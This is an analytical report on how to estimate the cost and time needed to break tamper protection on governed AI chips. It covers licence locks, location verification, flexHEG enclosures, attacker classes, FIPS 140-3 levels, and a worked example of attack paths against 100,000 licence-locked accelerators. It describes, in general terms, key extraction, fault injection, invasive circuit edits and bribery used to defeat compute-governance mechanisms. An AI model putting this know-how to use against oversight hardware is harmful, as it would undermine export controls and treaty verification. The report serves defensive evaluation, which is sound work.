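# Estimating what it would cost, and how long it would take, to break the tamper protection of governed AI chips

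## Governed AI chips and the two quantities to be estimated

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor for the bulk arithmetic, mostly matrix multiplication, used to train and run AI models. Frontier developers link these chips in very large numbers. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of more than 100,000 H100s. A governed AI chip is an accelerator with a built-in mechanism that reports on or restricts its use, and that its holder may want to defeat. This is usually called a hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning a function in the chip or its board that supports a rule.

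AI chips are easier to regulate than data and algorithms, which can be copied easily, because chips are physical objects that someone must hold and only a handful of firms make. High-end data-centre AI chips also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules built into them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected. The most immediate use is enforcing export controls, since O'Gara and colleagues point to evidence that AI chips are being diverted on a large scale to countries under US restrictions. They also concede that this kind of monitoring could leak trade secrets and give a government too much power, and that it has a troubling precedent in the Clipper chip, a US encryption chip of the 1990s with a built-in backdoor for the authorities.

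### Three proposed mechanisms

For location verification, servers at known places would send the chip a challenge, and the chip would reply with a signature made with its own private key. The delay before each reply gives an estimate of the chip's distance from that server, and several estimates together narrow down where the chip is. The method depends on the chip's holder being unable to read the key, because a second device with the same key could answer from somewhere else.

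Under offline licensing, a chip would run at full capacity only with a valid licence, a signed digital token good for a set amount of computation on that chip alone. A meter would count the computation, and the chip would slow down or stop when the licence ran out. Intel already sells access to some chip functions through licences, so the commercial part of the idea has a precedent.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are the most ambitious of the proposals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the accelerator in an enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", which monitors the data going in and out and can attest to it or enforce rules on it. Tampering with the enclosure would wipe the secret keys and, optionally, ruin the chip. The stated aim is an enclosure that resists even highly motivated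 states, though according to the paper, early versions may have to compromise on security.

### Tampering and the three families of attack

Chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders. With a governed chip, the attacker is the person who physically has the chip and can work on it for as long as they like. Tampering means reading or altering the hardware so that the rule no longer binds, for instance by copying out a private key or making a meter undercount.

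O'Gara and colleagues define terms for tamper protection partly by the attacker's budget. A tamper-proof measure makes tampering impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker, while a tamper-resistant measure makes it too expensive for some of them but not all. A tamper-evident measure lets an inspector notice quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but does not prevent it. Calling an enclosure tamper-proof therefore implies an estimate of what it would cost to break.

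Ross Anderson's chapter *Tamper Resistance* (2020) covers thirty years of attacks on smartcards and bank security modules and sorts the physical attacks by how far they go into the chip.

A non-invasive attack leaves the package intact and works through power, timing, signals or emissions. It needs measuring equipment and, above all, skill in signal processing. Smartcard makers had known since the 1980s that the current a chip draws could in theory reveal its keys. When Paul Kocher announced an efficient way to extract keys from it in 1998, every smartcard on the market turned out to be highly vulnerable, and developing countermeasures set the industry back a couple of years. Some non-invasive attacks, such as those that rely on timing, can work from a distance.

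Semi-invasive attacks remove the packaging but do not break the passivation layer, the thin glass coating over the circuit. They typically use light to disturb or read the chip. Anderson and his colleague Sergei Skorobogatov reported an early version in 2002 that used cheap equipment, a photographic flashgun on a microscope. Finer circuits require infrared lasers, special lenses and much more careful sample preparation, and even then the aim is often imprecise. According to the chapter, the method still works on 28-nanometre silicon, but leading AI accelerators have considerably finer features.

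An invasive attack opens the package and probes or alters the circuit itself. The basic tool is a probing station, a microscope with fine manipulators, which the semiconductor industry uses for testing and sells second-hand. Where a protective mesh covers the circuit, the attacker may also need a focused ion beam, a laboratory machine that can cut and add tiny conductors on a chip. Few attackers would have to buy one, since they can be rented for about a hundred dollars an hour, according to Anderson. Skilled reverse engineers are the scarce resource, but their work can also be bought. Services in China charge about 30 cents a gate to reconstruct a circuit, or $30,000 for a typical smartcard of 100,000 gates.

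These prices do not transfer directly to AI chips. An accelerator draws hundreds of watts, runs at gigahertz speeds and may combine several pieces of silicon in one package, whereas much of the research literature, as O'Gara and colleagues note, concerns low-power cards and microcontrollers. Small features and many metal layers make a security function harder to find and attack, but the chip's heat makes a sealed enclosure harder to build. Which effect matters more is an open question that studying smartcards cannot settle.

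### Cost-to-break and time-to-break

Cost-to-break is the least an attacker must spend to reach a stated goal against a stated number of chips. Time-to-break is the time from first access to the chip until the attacker has unlocked that number of chips. An attacker can shorten this time by hiring more people and renting more machines, but only for work that can be done in parallel.

The cost measure goes back to Stuart Schechter, then at Harvard, who argued in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002) that software firms underinvested in security because buyers had no number by which to compare products. He proposed using the cost to break, "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability". He did not present this measure as new, since cryptographers already judged a cipher by what an adversary would pay for the cheapest tools and the best known techniques.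 He proposed applying it to whole products and measuring it by offering cash rewards for vulnerabilities.

Schechter illustrates the measure with a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000, which one might call strong enough to protect $100 from a thief. Schechter adds in a footnote that this holds only if the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. This condition is especially important for governed chips because every chip of a kind has the same mechanism, so an attacker who pays once to find a break can use it many times.

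Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked out what follows. They consider a packaged system that many organisations install, and a thief who finds one unreported flaw and uses it on victim after victim. Let L be the loot from a successful theft, s the chance of success, c the chance of conviction, F the fine, and d the chance that any one use exposes the flaw and leads to a patch. A single theft brings in sL − cF on average. The thief can go on to the next victim with probability 1 − d, so the expected takings form a geometric series, and its sum is the value of the flaw:

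E = (sL − cF) / d

Suppose, for illustration, that each theft yields $100, always succeeds and carries no penalty, and that each use has a 2% chance of revealing the flaw. The flaw is then worth $5,000 to the thief, so a cost-to-break of $1,000 would not deter them. Doubling that chance, d, halves the flaw's value, which is why Schechter and Smith stress the importance of victims detecting attacks and sharing what they learn.

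The formula fits governed chips badly in two ways. First, a burgled organisation wants to notice the burglary, but the holder of a governed chip attacks their own property in their own building, so d may be very small. Second, the formula assumes an endless supply of victims, so the value it gives grows without limit as d approaches zero. In practice, the number of chips on hand and their remaining working life would limit that value. FlexHEG offers a partial answer. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block the chip unless it receives new firmware every three months or so. This would restore some chance of a patch, provided the break has not already disabled the part that does the blocking.

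The other mismatch is the attacker's motive. Schechter and Smith assume the attackers are thieves who, unlike terrorists, will not mount an attack at an expected loss. A state that wants computing power for weapons or intelligence work may value it well above the market price. Making the attack unprofitable might not stop such a state, but a high enough cost could still limit how many chips it unlocks and how soon.

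### What a rated safe can and cannot promise

Manufacturers have long sold safes rated by how many minutes they resist attack, and *Cyberspace Underwriters Laboratories* (Tan, 1999) proposed rating computer security the same way. The US standard, ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), has classes such as TL-15 and TL-30 for attack with tools and TRTL-30 for attack with torches and tools. Some classes cover only the door and front face, while those with the suffix X6 also cover the body. The toughest class in UL (2009), a bulletin on the same standard, is TXTL-60X6, which adds explosives. The number after the hyphen is the net working time in minutes. According to Safe and Vault Store, a retailer, the clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary takes far longer.

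The security researcher Matt Blaze admired the precision of these ratings and explained their limits in *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (2004). He writes that the tests assume an attacker with laboratory conditions, the best equipment on the market and expert technique, which makes the rated times look alarmingly low. Some US government containers are rated at zero minutes against forced entry, yet opening one in the field may take an hour or more. A rating is therefore not much use as an upper bound on a burglar's time, and it is not a lower bound either, because a tool or technique unknown to the testers could cut the time sharply. Blaze treats the ratings as guidelines for comparing safes, and as rough lower bounds only if tools stop improving.

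A rating also covers only the route that the testers took. Many strong-looking safes have locks that a practised person can manipulate open without leaving a trace, so the time needed to cut through the steel is irrelevant to that person. The problem is worse with electronic locks. *Hacking Electronic Safes* (Schneier, 2025) reports that two researchers found two ways into safes with Securam Prologic locks. One exploits an unlocking feature meant for locksmiths and, according to the researchers, needs no specialised hardware.

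Clipper's backers claimed that its tamper protection could withstand a very sophisticated, well-funded adversary. In Anderson's account, Clipper also failed through its protocol, not its tamper resistance. Matt Blaze, who later wrote the safecracking survey, found that a check value in the protocol was only 16 bits long, too short to stop users from getting round the government's access. The cost of getting through the silicon is therefore the cost-to-break only if there is no cheaper way in.

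The comparison with safes does not extend to how long the protection must last. Thirty minutes of resistance is useful to a jeweller because an alarm will bring a guard. No guard is coming for a chip in its holder's own data centre, so an attacker has until the next inspection, if the rules provide for one, or otherwise until the end of the chip's useful life, which O'Gara and colleagues put at around three years. A break that takes four years to find would unlock mostly obsolete hardware, unless the next generation of chips shares the flaw.

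### Why one number is never enough

Burglary ratings for safes at least specify the attacker's tools, whereas the statement that a chip "costs a million dollars to break" doesn't specify the attacker, their goal, the number of chips or the date. Changing any of these can change the cost substantially.

The number of chips an attacker has to break depends on the goal. To run unlicensed work on a thousand chips, an attacker has to free all thousand from the licence check. To get around a cap on how many chips may work together, the attacker may need to break only a few, because O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices might bridge clusters that are separate on paper.

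How the cost grows with the number of chips depends on the design. Pay-TV cards often shared one secret key, so a pirate who extracted it could make counterfeits in bulk, whereas breaking a bank card opens only one account. The pay-TV case is close to a class break, which, once found, opens every chip of a kind at almost no further cost. Knowing only the cost of breaking the first card would not have revealed this difference between the two designs.

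The cost of a given technique depends on the attacker's situation. A covert attacker has to spend money to avoid being detected through missing chips, visible damage or contractors who talk, while an overt attacker can skip those expenses. The cost also depends on the date. O'Gara and colleagues observe that electron microscopes and focused ion beams are both getting cheaper, so an estimate that gives no date will be somewhat inaccurate.

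Chips have no direct equivalent of the safe rating, but two certification schemes come close. FIPS 140-3, the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, has four security levels. The Common Criteria are an international framework for evaluating security products, in which evaluators score an attack by the time, skill, knowledge, samples and equipment it needs.

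## Specifying the attack and the attacker

An estimator has to specify the attack before either scheme is of much use. A claim specific enough to check might be that an attacker who has 100,000 licence-locked chips, and does not care about being detected, must spend at least $10 million to run all of them without licences within two years. This claim states the attacker's goal, the number of chips, the deadline and whether detection matters.

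### Goal, number, deadline and detection

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) shows that the number of chips an attacker must compromise can vary widely with the goal. An attacker who wants sensitive data may need to compromise only one device, whereas getting round a licensing rule may mean modifying thousands or millions. Forging a report usually requires a number in between. A developer who wants to hide part of a training run has to falsify only the records of the chips that did the hidden work, for instance by resetting their counters.

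The attacker's goal also determines whether the chip must still work after the attack. *SoK*, a review by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, distinguishes attacks carried out at the attacker's desk from attacks on a system while it is installed. Someone who only wants a key can work at the desk and ruin the chip, provided they extract the key first. Someone who wants to run unlicensed work needs a chip that can go back into the server, stay cool and compute correctly for years. The cost of extracting a key is therefore a poor guide to the cost of unlocking a chip and keeping it working, unless the key unlocks it.

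The attacker's latest possible deadline is the end of the chips' useful life. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that an old generation of accelerators stops mattering for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one is launched. Compulsory firmware updates can set a much shorter deadline for an attacker who relies on a firmware flaw. But some designs might include a slow basic mode that nobody can revoke, and the maker could not patch a flaw in that mode without the user's cooperation.

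Whether detection matters depends on what the attacker stands to lose. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies a model by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which a covert attacker will not cheat if

p × C > G

where p is the chance of detection, C the cost of getting caught and G the expected gain. For an overt attacker C is close to zero, so inspections deter nothing and only the cost of the attack itself stands in the way.

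The number of chips the holder tampers with also affects p. Suppose an inspector examines 100 chips at random out of 100,000 and always recognises a tampered one. If the holder has tampered with k chips, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − (1 − k/100,000)^100. For ten tampered chips that is 1%, and for a thousand it is 63%. The holder can therefore probably avoid detection if the attack requires opening only a few chips, but not if it requires opening them all. Inspection only catches attacks that leave a mark, though. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to look for firmware flaws that offer plausible deniability, and to report a few missing chips as "lost".

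### The cheapest path sets the cost

Cost-to-break is the minimum over all the paths that satisfy the specification:

cost-to-break = min(C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ)

Each C is the total cost of every step in one path. A path may have several steps, such as bribing a technician and then using the technician's access to copy a key. Only the cheapest path counts, after excluding any that take too long, free too few chips or would expose an attacker who has to stay hidden.

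Suppose that defeating a chip's enclosure would cost $50 million and stealing the key that signs its licences would cost $5 million. The cost-to-break is $5 million, the cost of the cheaper attack. Making the enclosure ten times harder to defeat would not change it. Protecting the key better would raise it, but only to $50 million, because an attacker could then defeat the enclosure instead.

The fastest way to break a chip may not be the cheapest. A state in a hurry might pay for a crash laboratory programme, while a patient one would wait for a bribe to work, so a chip's cost-to-break can depend on the attacker's deadline.

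Most known attacks do not require breaking through the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne list six kinds of attack on flexHEG, only one of which is physical tampering with the chip's restrictions. The other five are exploiting a firmware bug, finding workloads that the rule misclassifies, using a backdoor planted during design or manufacture, secretly connecting clusters that are supposed to be separate, and attacking the infrastructure that authorises the chips, for example by stealing its keys.

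A stolen signing key is especially damaging because it works on every chip that accepts its signatures. Whether the maker can recover depends on the design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposed licence lock that stores its public keys in mask ROM, which cannot be changed after manufacture. If a chip had only one such key and the matching private key were stolen, the chip would keep accepting forged licences until it was scrapped.

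The estimate should also include bribery. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list 44 ways of stealing AI research secrets in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. One is breaking hardware security, and others include bribes, extortion, seduction and getting a spy hired. The experts at their workshop consistently ranked such human routes as the greatest threat. That ranking may not apply to licence keys. A researcher can give away a training technique in conversation, but a well-kept signing key never leaves a secure device, and perhaps no employee knows it. However, someone has permission to use that device, and an attacker could bribe that person to sign licences without learning the key.

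A strong enclosure is still useful. Harrison and colleagues say that attacking a circuit board is much cheaper than attacking a chip, partly because the features on a board are between a hundred and a million times larger. If the chips on a board authenticate each other and encrypt what passes between them, the attacker loses that cheaper option and has to attack the silicon. For many products that is enough protection. Microsoft treated every exposed pin on the Xbox One's board as a target but did not worry about attacks on the chip, which would cost more than several video games. Harrison and colleagues consider chip attacks a realistic threat when the adversary is a state.

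### Describing the attacker

The oldest of the common schemes, from IBM's *Transaction Security System* (Abraham, Dolan and colleagues, 1991), sorts attackers into three classes. Class I, "clever outsiders", are intelligent but have limited knowledge of the system and only moderately sophisticated equipment. They tend to exploit an existing weakness. Class II, "knowledgeable insiders", have specialist training, experience and often very good instruments. Class III, "funded organisations", can assemble teams of specialists, buy the most advanced tools and recruit Class II attackers.

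These classes are easy to remember but too coarse for governed chips. Class III includes both a major intelligence agency and a piracy business with a few million dollars, although the agency can spend hundreds of times as much. The classes also leave out whether the attacker has to stay hidden.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts. These correspond roughly to whether the chip's holder has little interest in tampering, would tamper only in secret, or would tamper even if it would be detected. "Adversary" here means anyone trying to get around the governance mechanism, including an ordinary company evading a regulation. CNAS thinks tamper evidence could be enough where occasional inspections are possible, but that the chip otherwise needs something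 closer to tamper-proofing. It also warns that makers of commercial chips do not typically design their security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

The CNAS contexts don't include budgets. Estimators can take these from RAND, a US research organisation, whose *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still used the same definitions in 2026.

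| Level | Type of operation | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from a range of professions | A year | $10 million |
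| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

Each level includes the abilities of those below it, and RAND describes the levels as points on a continuum. The largest jumps in budget are from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5, each a factor of a hundred. Judged by budget alone, a chip that costs $50 million to break would be beyond a standard state operation but easily within reach of a top-priority one.

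The OC budgets understate an attacker's resources because they leave out what it already owns. OC4 allows $10 million for 100 people working for a year, or $100,000 a person for salaries, equipment and everything else, which is plausible only if the laboratories already exist. The definition does grant an OC4 operation "vast infrastructure" and the help of the state. RAND notes that, for attacks in general, a state with tools and teams in place faces a marginal cost for one more attack far below the full cost of developing it. An estimate that includes the price of a focused ion beam the state bought ten years ago will therefore be too high. The top cyber-capable nations can also run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so $10 million does not limit what they would spend if the chips mattered to them.

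The scale also fits governed chips poorly because RAND designed it for thieves trying to get into someone else's organisation. Most of the levels assume the attacker starts with no access, but the holder of a governed chip has full access. A cloud company may also have a large budget and excellent engineers but no experience of covert operations. The people, time and money in the table are still useful for describing such a company, but the names of the levels may mislead.

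Ansari adapts the idea to governed chips with three tiers: commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. Firms would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks, non-state groups could add selective physical attacks, and states could edit circuits in specialised laboratories. Ansari argues that editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible even for a state, and that a backdoor inserted into an entire production run is the more serious danger. Petrie and Aarne are less sure that chip-by-chip attacks are implausible. They think it depends on how often the modification succeeds, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each chip takes. An estimator would have to find out all three.

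### Four scenarios for the same chip

An appendix to Petrie and Aarne's report works through four uses of flexHEG, and much of the specification follows from the use.

For domestic oversight, the attacker is an AI developer who must avoid detection. Fear of whistleblowers would probably confine the scheme to a few trusted employees, which would limit how many chips they could open. But a larger group is possible, since dozens of Volkswagen employees were involved when the company cheated on emissions tests.

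When the chips are used to verify a treaty, the attacker is a state. It still works covertly, because if it broke the treaty openly there would be nothing left to verify, but it might employ hundreds of specialists. It may also have helped design or make the hardware, and could have arranged for the enclosure to be vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack. In that case, it did the difficult part of the work before it received any chips. An estimate of time-to-break that starts at first access would then be misleadingly short if the estimator knew about the weakness, and misleadingly long otherwise.

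Enforcing a treaty is harder because the restriction has to hold even after a state withdraws. The state can then openly assign thousands of experts to the attack and turn any successful method into a routine procedure for its whole stock of chips. A tamper-evident seal is useless by then. Petrie and Aarne conclude that the enclosure would have to disable the accelerator permanently before the attacker got through.

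In the remaining use, which is defensive, the chip's owner wants the protection to work, and the attacker is an outsider or a rogue employee trying to steal the model's weights. A high cost per additional chip could be decisive in treaty enforcement, but it does not reassure the owner here, because one compromised device might be enough for the attacker.

### A licence-locked accelerator

The running example is a hypothetical accelerator that runs at full capacity only with a valid licence. One holder has 100,000 units, each with five years of service left, and wants to run all of them without licences. The holder is a state or is backed by one, and in the base case does not care about detection. The fleet has 500,000 chip-years of service left. If the holder frees every chip after exactly two years, 300,000 chip-years remain.

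The example resembles real proposals. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) argues for building off-switches into chips to protect against theft and diversion. In the design Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip would each check for a licence and block some essential logic if there is none. Ten thousand blocks of under 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1% of an H100.

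The holder has three paths to choose from:

- **Path A** recovers a secret shared by all the chips. The holder may destroy a few chips in the process, but can then unlock the rest with the secret.
- **Path B** repeats a non-invasive fault on each chip. A fault here is a brief disturbance, for instance in the supply voltage, that makes the licence check give the wrong answer.
- **Path C** repeats an invasive circuit edit on each chip. The holder has to accept that some chips will not work afterwards.

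Path A exists only if the designers put a shared secret in the chips. They could avoid it by storing only a public key, which is enough to check a licence but not to forge one. The example assumes they used a shared secret, because the pay-TV industry made the same mistake with its cards.

Path B is cheap to repeat only if its effect lasts through restarts. Large clusters are unreliable. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's Llama 3 training run, on 16,000 H100s, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. If every restart brought the lock back, the holder would need to leave attack equipment attached to each chip. The example assumes one successful fault per chip.

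Path C is limited by time. If finding the right edit takes two years, the holder has three years left to edit 100,000 chips. That means editing about 91 a day, working every day, and the last chips would be unlocked just as their service life ends. Spreading the lock over thousands of blocks could make each edit even slower. But it might also help an attacker on path B, since Ansari doubts that such small blocks have room for good protection against faults.

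The example excludes stealing the maker's signing key, bribing its staff and planting a backdoor at the factory. The cheapest of A, B and C is therefore only an upper limit on the cost-to-break, and a holder with a well-placed spy might pay much less.

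## Reading a FIPS 140-3 validation

A FIPS 140-3 certificate applies to a cryptographic module, meaning the hardware or software that handles keys and encryption inside a boundary the vendor draws. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the programme that issues the certificates. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory to test the module, and the programme reviews the laboratory's report. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* names two international standards, ISO/IEC 19790:2012 as the source of the requirements and ISO/IEC 24759:2017 as the source of the tests. For each requirement, ISO/IEC 24759 sets out the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must take.

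A certificate covers less than the product's name suggests. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023), for an IBM plug-in cryptography card for servers, lists ten hardware part numbers with particular firmware versions and applies only while the card runs in its approved mode. NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021) covers the ENFORCER R1, a sealed computer made by Private Machines, but excludes some components, which an accompanying document identifies.

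For a governed chip, an estimator would first check that the governing function lies inside the cryptographic boundary. If the vendor's boundary covers the key store but not the licence meter, the validation is no evidence about the meter. The validation is also no evidence against a backdoor planted at the factory, because the standard has no supply-chain requirements, as NIST points out.

### Physical requirements at the four levels

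Physical security is one of eleven areas in ISO/IEC 19790, and the laboratory rates each area separately.

Level 1 requires production-grade components, meaning ordinary commercial parts with the usual protective coating. The tester confirms this by inspecting the module and the vendor's documents. Almost any chip on the market would pass.

Level 2 adds tamper evidence. The covering must hide the interior and show marks if someone tampers with it. Doors and removable covers need tamper-evident seals or pick-resistant locks. The tester looks for gaps that expose the interior, tries to get past the covering or seals, and checks whether the attempt leaves a trace.

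At level 3, the module needs a hard coating or a strong enclosure, and removing or penetrating it must be likely to wreck the module. Opening a door or removable cover must trigger zeroisation, the immediate erasure of unprotected secret keys. Ventilation holes must not let a probe through. The tester tries to break in, opens any covers and confirms that the keys have been erased.

Level 3 also covers extreme temperatures and voltages, which can make a chip misbehave in ways that help an attacker. The vendor can build in environmental failure protection, which shuts the module down or erases its keys when conditions leave the normal range. Alternatively, the laboratory can push the module outside that range and check that its security holds. Temperature tests can run from −100°C to 200°C, but they stop early if the module shuts down, erases its keys or fails permanently.

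Level 4 requires the built-in environmental protection, so testing alone is no longer enough. A multi-chip module also needs a tamper-detection envelope on every side. The envelope must sense cutting, drilling, grinding, melting or dissolving, and must trigger zeroisation before the attacker reaches the keys. The tester attacks the envelope to check that this happens. The module must also resist fault injection, the kind of disturbance used on path B of the running example, and the vendor must document how it does so. A single-chip module can meet the level 4 requirement for its covering with a hard coating, if peeling off or dissolving the coating would probably destroy the chip, so a level 4 rating on a single chip doesn't guarantee an envelope with sensors.

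### What a level leaves out

None of the four levels specifies an attacker's budget, a number of hours or a score. A TL-30 safe, by contrast, has resisted a stated class of tools for thirty minutes. A FIPS module passes or fails, and phrases such as "high probability" of serious damage have no number attached. Two enclosures could both be validated at level 4 even if one cost $200,000 to defeat and the other $20 million. The Common Criteria do score attacks, which makes them easier to turn into an estimate.

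Non-invasive attacks are a larger gap. ISO/IEC 19790 covers them in a separate area, with laboratory tests at levels 3 and 4, and Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a vendor's guide, presents this testing as new in the standard. However, NIST modifies the ISO requirements through special publications. The one on non-invasive attacks, SP 800-140F, approved no test metrics when NIST issued it in 2020, so laboratories had nothing to test against. Defences against power analysis fell under a catch-all area, "mitigation of other attacks", where a vendor may claim nothing. An estimator should therefore check the module's entry and not assume that a high level includes these tests.

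Even a high-level certificate may not be evidence that a module resists power analysis. The IBM card's certificate gives it overall level 4 under the older FIPS 140-2, but lists "mitigation of other attacks" as "N/A". The card may still resist power analysis.

A module's physical security level can be higher than its overall level, which equals the lowest rating among the areas that apply. Apple labels some of its key-store modules "SL2/PHY3" on NIST's list of modules in testing, meaning level 2 overall and level 3 for physical security. One configuration of the IBM 4758, an older coprocessor, has overall level 3 but physical level 4, according to a record that Cryptsoft reproduces. Cryptsoft's *Certificate 117* covers another 4758 with the same overall level, but its physical rating is only level 3 with extra environmental protection. The model name and overall level are therefore not enough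 to identify the enclosure.

### The position in late 2026

FIPS 140-2 validations ended on 21 September 2026. NIST has moved the remaining certificates to a historical list, and its rules let US and Canadian agencies keep using those modules only in existing systems. A FIPS 140-3 module stays on the active list for five years after validation. The FIPS 140-2 end date was administrative and did not make any device easier to break. Attacks on a FIPS 140-3 module may become cheaper than they were when the laboratory tested it, even while the module is on the active list.

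ISO published new editions of both standards in 2025, but FIPS 140-3 refers to the 2012 and 2017 texts by date. A new ISO edition does not change what an existing certificate covers.

The validation queue is long. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the US government's authorisation programme for cloud services, counted 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratory testing. The delay matters for AI chips because they age quickly. The H100 received its certificate on 28 July 2026, according to NIST, nearly four years after Nvidia started shipping it. By then the chip had reached or passed the age at which, Epoch AI estimates, an accelerator generation stops mattering for frontier development. It was validated at overall level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that worked on the validation. Nvidia seems to be starting earlier with its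 next generation, since sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that in September 2026 NIST was reviewing a module named after Nvidia's Vera processor.

Very few devices have ever reached level 4. Petrie and Aarne counted four on sale in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. The sec-certs entry *ENFORCER R1* also records that device at level 4. The ENFORCER R1 and the IBM card described above both had FIPS 140-2 certificates, so they are no longer on the active list. NIST's *Certificate #3164* lists an earlier IBM card, the 4767, as historical too.

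One probable replacement, the ENFORCER R2, received a FIPS 140-3 certificate on 9 November 2026 after waiting for review since at least September 2025. CyberSecTools' product directory entry, *Private Machines Inc*, describes it as "engineered to meet" level 4, which is a design aim and doesn't prove that it was awarded that level. IBM's coprocessors do not appear by name among the active certificates that NIST issued between late August 2024 and mid-November 2026, or on its list of modules in laboratory testing at the end of November.

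The best-supported figure for late 2026 is therefore one probable level 4 device, down from four. More devices could have level 4 *physical* security, because a weaker rating in another area lowers a module's overall level. NIST's active list had 754 certificates in mid-November but shows neither the overall nor the physical level, so a full count would require opening each hardware certificate.

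### Putting a level 4 enclosure around an accelerator

The existing devices show that a sealed enclosure can hold a useful computer. IBM's is a plug-in card, and Private Machines advertises full x86 computing, as in ordinary servers. Neither has to dissipate nearly as much heat as an AI accelerator. Petrie and Aarne put the power draw of a single Nvidia B200 at up to 1,200 watts, whereas a standard expansion slot supplies at most 75 watts to a card.

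All that heat has to cross an envelope that is supposed to have no unguarded openings. The designer could put the envelope between the chip and its cooling plate, where it would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well, or extend it around the cooling system. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metallised foam that blocks any straight path inside, and using radio measurements to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could transfer its heat to a second loop at the boundary. None of these proposals is a validated product, and the radio-sensing prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite had been tested for detection only with metal probes.

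Data has to cross the boundary too, and anything outside it needs encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to neighbouring chips, at 900 gigabytes a second, would take about 3% of the chip's computing power:

(900 × 10⁹ bytes/s × 75 operations/byte) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations/s) ≈ 3%

Encrypting the traffic to the chip's own memory would take about 11%, which is a good reason to keep the memory inside the envelope. Dedicated encryption circuits might reduce both figures. The overhead for the links therefore seems manageable, but the cooling still needs a working design.

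Reliability may be the harder problem at scale. The sensors have to distinguish an attack from a hot day, a power dip or a failing fan. If they wrongly destroyed one chip in a thousand each year, the holder in the running example would lose about 100 of its 100,000 accelerators annually. Repairs are also difficult, because a way for technicians to open the enclosure gives attackers something else to exploit. Sealing a whole rack with some spare accelerators inside would make repairs less urgent, but one successful break would then expose every chip in the rack.

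Even a perfect level 4 response might not enforce a licence. FIPS requires the module to erase its secrets, but the holder in the running example wants computing power. If the accelerator still works without its keys, the holder may not mind losing them. Petrie and Aarne consider encrypting firmware that the chip needs to run, so that losing the key also stops the chip. But a determined attacker would need to get that firmware only once, perhaps from a single rogue employee, to get every chip working again. Alternatively, the tamper response could permanently damage the accelerator, but this goes beyond what FIPS requires and would make a false alarm much more expensive.

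A vendor could avoid most of these difficulties by validating only a small security processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest a process similar to FIPS certification for flexHEG's guarantee processor. The heat would stay outside the boundary, but so would the connection between the security processor and the accelerator, which an attacker might interfere with while leaving the certified part untouched. Building the processor and accelerator into the same piece of silicon would make this harder. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware among the field's unsolved problems.

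### What an estimator can infer

An estimator can infer nothing about the cost of a physical attack from physical level 1. Level 2 matters only if someone will inspect the chips. It gives some support to the assumption in the earlier inspection example that an inspector recognises a tampered chip. Level 2 adds almost nothing to the cost-to-break for the overt holder in the running example.

At level 3, the estimator can expect an invasive attacker to ruin some chips, at least while learning, which means a lower yield and more work per chip on path C. The estimator can't tell from the level how much lower the yield will be, and a holder with 100,000 accelerators can lose a few hundred while learning and still have nearly all of them left.

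A Level 4 validation is evidence that an attacker will have to defeat active sensors, unless the module is a single chip relying on its coating. The sensors probably make identification (finding a first successful attack) slower and more expensive, but exploitation (repeating the attack on the next chip) may not be expensive. Petrie and Aarne think that states can likely compromise the best current enclosures, but they find the cost per device difficult to estimate. They also note that nobody has publicly broken the current IBM and Private Machines devices, though an older IBM coprocessor was broken. Little is public about how the current devices work, so outsiders have little basis for estimating what an attack would cost.

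The levels only rank enclosures. An estimator can reasonably expect a level 4 enclosure to be harder to open than a level 3 enclosure of the same type, but cannot multiply the cost of opening the level 3 enclosure by a standard factor to get the cost for level 4. On path A, the holder needs to get through only one enclosure, whatever its level.

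## Scoring an attack under the Common Criteria

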